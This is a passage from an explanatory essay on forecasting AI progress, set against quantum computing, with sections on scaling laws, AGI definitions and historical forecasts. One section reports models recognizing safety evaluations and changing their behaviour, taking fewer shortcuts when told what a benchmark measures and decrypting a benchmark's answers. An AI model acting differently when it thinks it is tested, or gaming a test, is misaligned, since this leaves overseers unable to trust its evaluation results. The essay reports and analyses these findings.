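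| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI around 2050 | Impact like the industrial revolution | Open; algorithms improved far faster than assumed |
| LeCun | January 2022 | Text models never learn that objects move with a table | Answer the question | Wrong within 14 months |
| Marcus | May 2022 | No conversion of arbitrary proofs in 2029 | Computer-checked version | Very likely wrong |
| Marcus | May 2022 | No competent robot cook in 2029 | Any kitchen | Open |
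| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% for olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-medal score | Happened in July 2025 |
| Caplan | January 2023 | No A's on five of six exams before 2029 | His own grading | First A within two months |
| Hassabis | Early 2025 | Millennium problem in about 18 months | A correct solution | A few months late, by a rival |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in 3 to 6 months | Share of code written | True at some companies, by his account |

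The table probably makes both sides look worse than they were, because it lists famous claims, and people remember a confident prediction best when it fails. The pattern of errors is still useful. The failed denials concerned questions, exams and proofs that a model could attempt as soon as it was released, while the worst recent optimistic forecasts concerned jobs and services that also depended on hardware, regulators or customers.

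### Models as judges of research

Current models are much weaker at research that nobody can check automatically. According to Hong, the six models that fell short in Epoch AI's November 2026 test on its own work reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious flaw in a system meant to improve its work by reviewing it. However, two Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a contractor.

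Choosing what to work on is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, November 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Two scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and one scored below it.

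With only 92 pairs, guessing would give a score between about 40 and 60 percent in 19 out of 20 tries. The best model's 60 percent is therefore weak evidence of any judgment, and the lower scores in November don't show that newer models are worse. The test shows a gap between models and people, but it has too few pairs to measure slow progress in closing that gap.

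## Where the comparison between the two fields fails

The threshold theorem let believers in quantum computing derive their conclusion from stated conditions and well-tested physics. Aaronson can therefore argue that it would be "shocking and revolutionary" if large quantum computers turned out to be impossible. A halt in AI progress, by contrast, would not contradict any known law of physics. AI does have an advantage in principle, because human brains prove that general intelligence is physically possible, while nobody has found a large quantum computer in nature. But the existence of brains doesn't show that current methods will achieve general intelligence, or when.

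### Fitted curves instead of a theorem

AI's nearest substitute for a theory is the scaling law, a curve fitted to the results of past training runs. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next token in a text (the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next). The best-known version comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

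$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. One of them, $E$, is the loss that would remain however large the model and training text became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found that the original constants were wrong. The software that fitted them had stopped too early. The stated margin of error was also so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify, and Hoffmann's team had done fewer than 500. With its constants rounded, the corrected formula is

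$$L(N,D) \approx 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}.$$

For Chinchilla, the team's model with 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, this gives a loss of 1.97. That corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in seven. Unlimited parameters and text would reduce the loss only to 1.82, which corresponds to a probability of about one in six. Nobody could tell from the two losses which abilities the better model would gain.

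The two sets of constants give similar losses for Chinchilla itself but diverge at larger scales. A model with 12 times Chinchilla's parameters and 12 times its data would reach a loss of 1.80 under the original formula, but under the corrected formula the loss stays above 1.80 however large the model and dataset are.

The extrapolation works well over short distances. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a curve to models of up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the loss of 24 larger ones with an average error of 1.3 percent. That percentage understates the error, because most of the loss is the part that training can't remove, and 1 percent of the total loss for a model like Chinchilla is about an eighth of the rest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the standard formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power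 between the fitted and predicted models grew.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched four published sets of training runs for curves that fitted the data at least as well as the standard method's answer. At 300 times the largest training run, these curves' estimates of the computing power needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The difference is smaller when measured in years. At the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute that Scott Alexander reported, a factor of 14 takes about one year and a factor of 146 about two. If growth slowed to twofold a year, they would take about four and seven years.

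A model's abilities are harder to predict than its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in setup also mattered. One test of common-sense questions had an erratic trend in one study and a clean trend in another, and the two studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

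The best evidence on the other side is Apple's *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025), which predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks directly from training compute, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. But the largest test models used only 6.7 times as much compute as the models used to fit the curves, less than a year of growth at Alexander's rate. The researchers also left results less than 5 points above random guessing out of the fit, so the method can't predict when a model will first acquire an ability.

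The disagreement is partly about what else changes between models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss tracks ability closely as long as the training data stay the same. In practice developers keep changing the data, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with identical loss and substantially different abilities. The formula also leaves out further training after the main run, which can raise performance a good deal, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

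AI scaling laws have no theory behind them comparable to the threshold theorem, so AI forecasts should cover a wider range in both directions. A quantum computing skeptic who rejected the theorem had to say which of its conditions would fail, while someone who doubts a scaling law only has to say that the curve may bend. That objection is weaker, but nobody can rule it out.

### A target without an agreed definition

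Anyone can check whether a quantum computer has broken an RSA-2048 key, but no similar check exists for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Published definitions of AGI disagree about whether existing systems qualify.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. Its lowest level, "emerging AGI", requires a system to do about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers judged that ChatGPT had already reached this level, so OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra easily qualifies. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work. GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't meet this definition, since it didn't meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees on any task. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president,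 Greg Brockman, said the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, could eventually be seen as the start of AGI, which leaves the decision to later observers.

Transformative AI has a different problem, because it is defined by its effect on society rather than by properties of the system. A model could outperform nearly every professional and still not be transformative for years if hospitals, courts and regulators adopted it slowly. A model could also transform the economy while failing at some ordinary jobs, and so never meet the stricter definitions of AGI.

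Looser definitions of AGI give earlier forecasts, so two people can give dates decades apart while expecting the same events. To interpret a claim that AGI is near, a reader needs to know which definition the speaker has in mind. Companies have a reason to prefer looser definitions, so an announcement that AGI has arrived will probably come well before any change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

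### A product that pays for its successor

A quantum computer is almost useless until error correction works. Aaronson concedes that, judged by its commercial value so far, the field "looks like a colossal waste", but says the same was once true of nuclear power and aircraft. One of his readers objected that those technologies had obvious advantages over what they replaced. A quantum computer can efficiently calculate how a molecule changes over time, but chemists often want the molecule's lowest-energy state, which no known quantum algorithm finds efficiently without a good first guess. Aaronson answered that chemists he trusts also care about reaction rates and expect to have good guesses. Investors in quantum computing are therefore betting both that the technology will work and that it will be useful.

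AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next. Three of them had combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion by the end of 2025. This revenue makes their funding less dependent on investors' faith in future progress, so a disappointing year is less likely to stop the work. AI forecasts should therefore be earlier than the history of quantum computing would suggest.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute says that people are also using AI systems to accelerate AI research and development. How much this helps depends on what the systems can't yet do. Suppose AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project then takes $0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28$ of its former time, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research could go at most five times as fast while people did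 the remaining fifth. That fifth would probably include choosing what to work on, which current models have shown little skill at.

If the help grows with each generation, progress speeds up. METR's time horizon was about a work week in late 2026 and was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach a work year, taken as 2,000 hours, in about 20 months. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, it would take about 16 months. The difference is small at first, but shrinking doubling times also imply that the horizon becomes infinite after three years, which is a good reason not to extend that assumption far. If the doubling time went back to the seven months METR measured in 2025, reaching a work year would take more than three years.

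The doubling time has roughly halved since that measurement, as one would expect if AI were speeding up its own development. But larger budgets could have had the same effect, and METR changed its tasks between measurements. Quantum computers do little to improve the next quantum computer, although AI has begun to help with quantum computing too, as it did with the Caltech design for breaking encryption.

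Some of these differences give people more warning of advances in AI, and others could give them less. People who judged quantum computers only by the calculations the machines could do had little warning of what was coming, while AI users see new abilities every few months. But if AI speeds up research, a transformative system could follow an impressive one much sooner than earlier systems followed each other. Developers can also use a new model in their own research before anyone outside has seen it.

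### Systems that recognize a test

An experimenter can tune a quantum chip to do well on a test, as Gil Kalai suspected Google of doing, but the qubits don't behave differently because they are being tested. Recent AI models often recognize that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96 percent of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models within months.

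A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) complains that the company didn't say whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

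Experiments so far have given mixed results on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was right. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, that added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent, while the previous version barely changed. The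 two findings are compatible, since the line also revealed what the test was about.

Tests of ability can go wrong too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Scores inflated this way lead forecasters to expect AI abilities too early. In safety tests, nobody knows the direction of the error, and it may change from one model to the next. A forecaster can extend the trend in a quantum code's error rate with some confidence that the next chip will be tested on the same terms, but a trend in safety scores may partly reflect how well models recognize the tests.

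### One case, chosen late

Quantum computing is a good lesson about skeptics partly because people are looking back on it at a time when the skeptics are losing. Other technologies based on respectable physics turned out differently.

Fusion power is the closest parallel. In the mid-1950s the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense a fuel must be, and for how long, to release more energy than it loses. Like the threshold theorem, this was a definite condition based on accepted physics, and the sun already showed that fusion works. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 a laboratory first got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers put into the fuel, but the lasers had drawn more than a hundred times the energy gained from the grid. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid.

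Molecular nanotechnology has made less progress. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build products atom by atom, and he cited living cells as evidence that they were possible. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' "fingers" would be too large and too sticky to place atoms one at a time. Forty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose version. By contrast, the Wright brothers flew in 1903 while prominent scientists were still dismissing powered flight.

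Someone who had studied only fusion and nanotechnology would expect transformative AI much later than someone who had studied only flight and quantum computing. These four are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they can't supply a base rate. They do show that a sound argument that a technology is possible is compatible with almost any arrival date.

Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about risks from AI, have cited famous forecasting failures to argue that experts' confident denials deserve little trust. In a 2020 reply, the researcher Michael Aird largely agreed with their conclusion but found the evidence less clear than they had implied.

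- In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterward. Aird points out that Rutherford's remark provoked Szilard's idea, so the timing was not a coincidence, and that Rutherford may have been hiding what he really thought.
- Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and built the first reactor in 1942. When a colleague asked what he meant by remote, he said ten percent, so this may have been a reasonable forecast in misleading words.
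- Wilbur Wright said in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The only evidence is his own later account of a private remark.

Aird's more important objection is that the examples of expert failure are selected. If experts had made 1,000 confident denials and been right about 99 percent of them, there would still be ten failures for a writer to quote. A writer is therefore almost as likely to find a few failures if experts are usually right as if they are usually wrong.

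Some readers thought he had conceded too little. One argued that Rutherford's case is even worse for forecasters if a denial can inspire the discovery it rules out, and Aird partly accepted this. Another noted that selecting striking examples matters less when the pool of technologies is small. If nuclear weapons and aircraft are among the 100 most important technologies, at least 2 percent of such technologies surprised nearly everyone. That is enough to justify preparing for a surprise from AI, but far too little to show that people who expect one are usually right.
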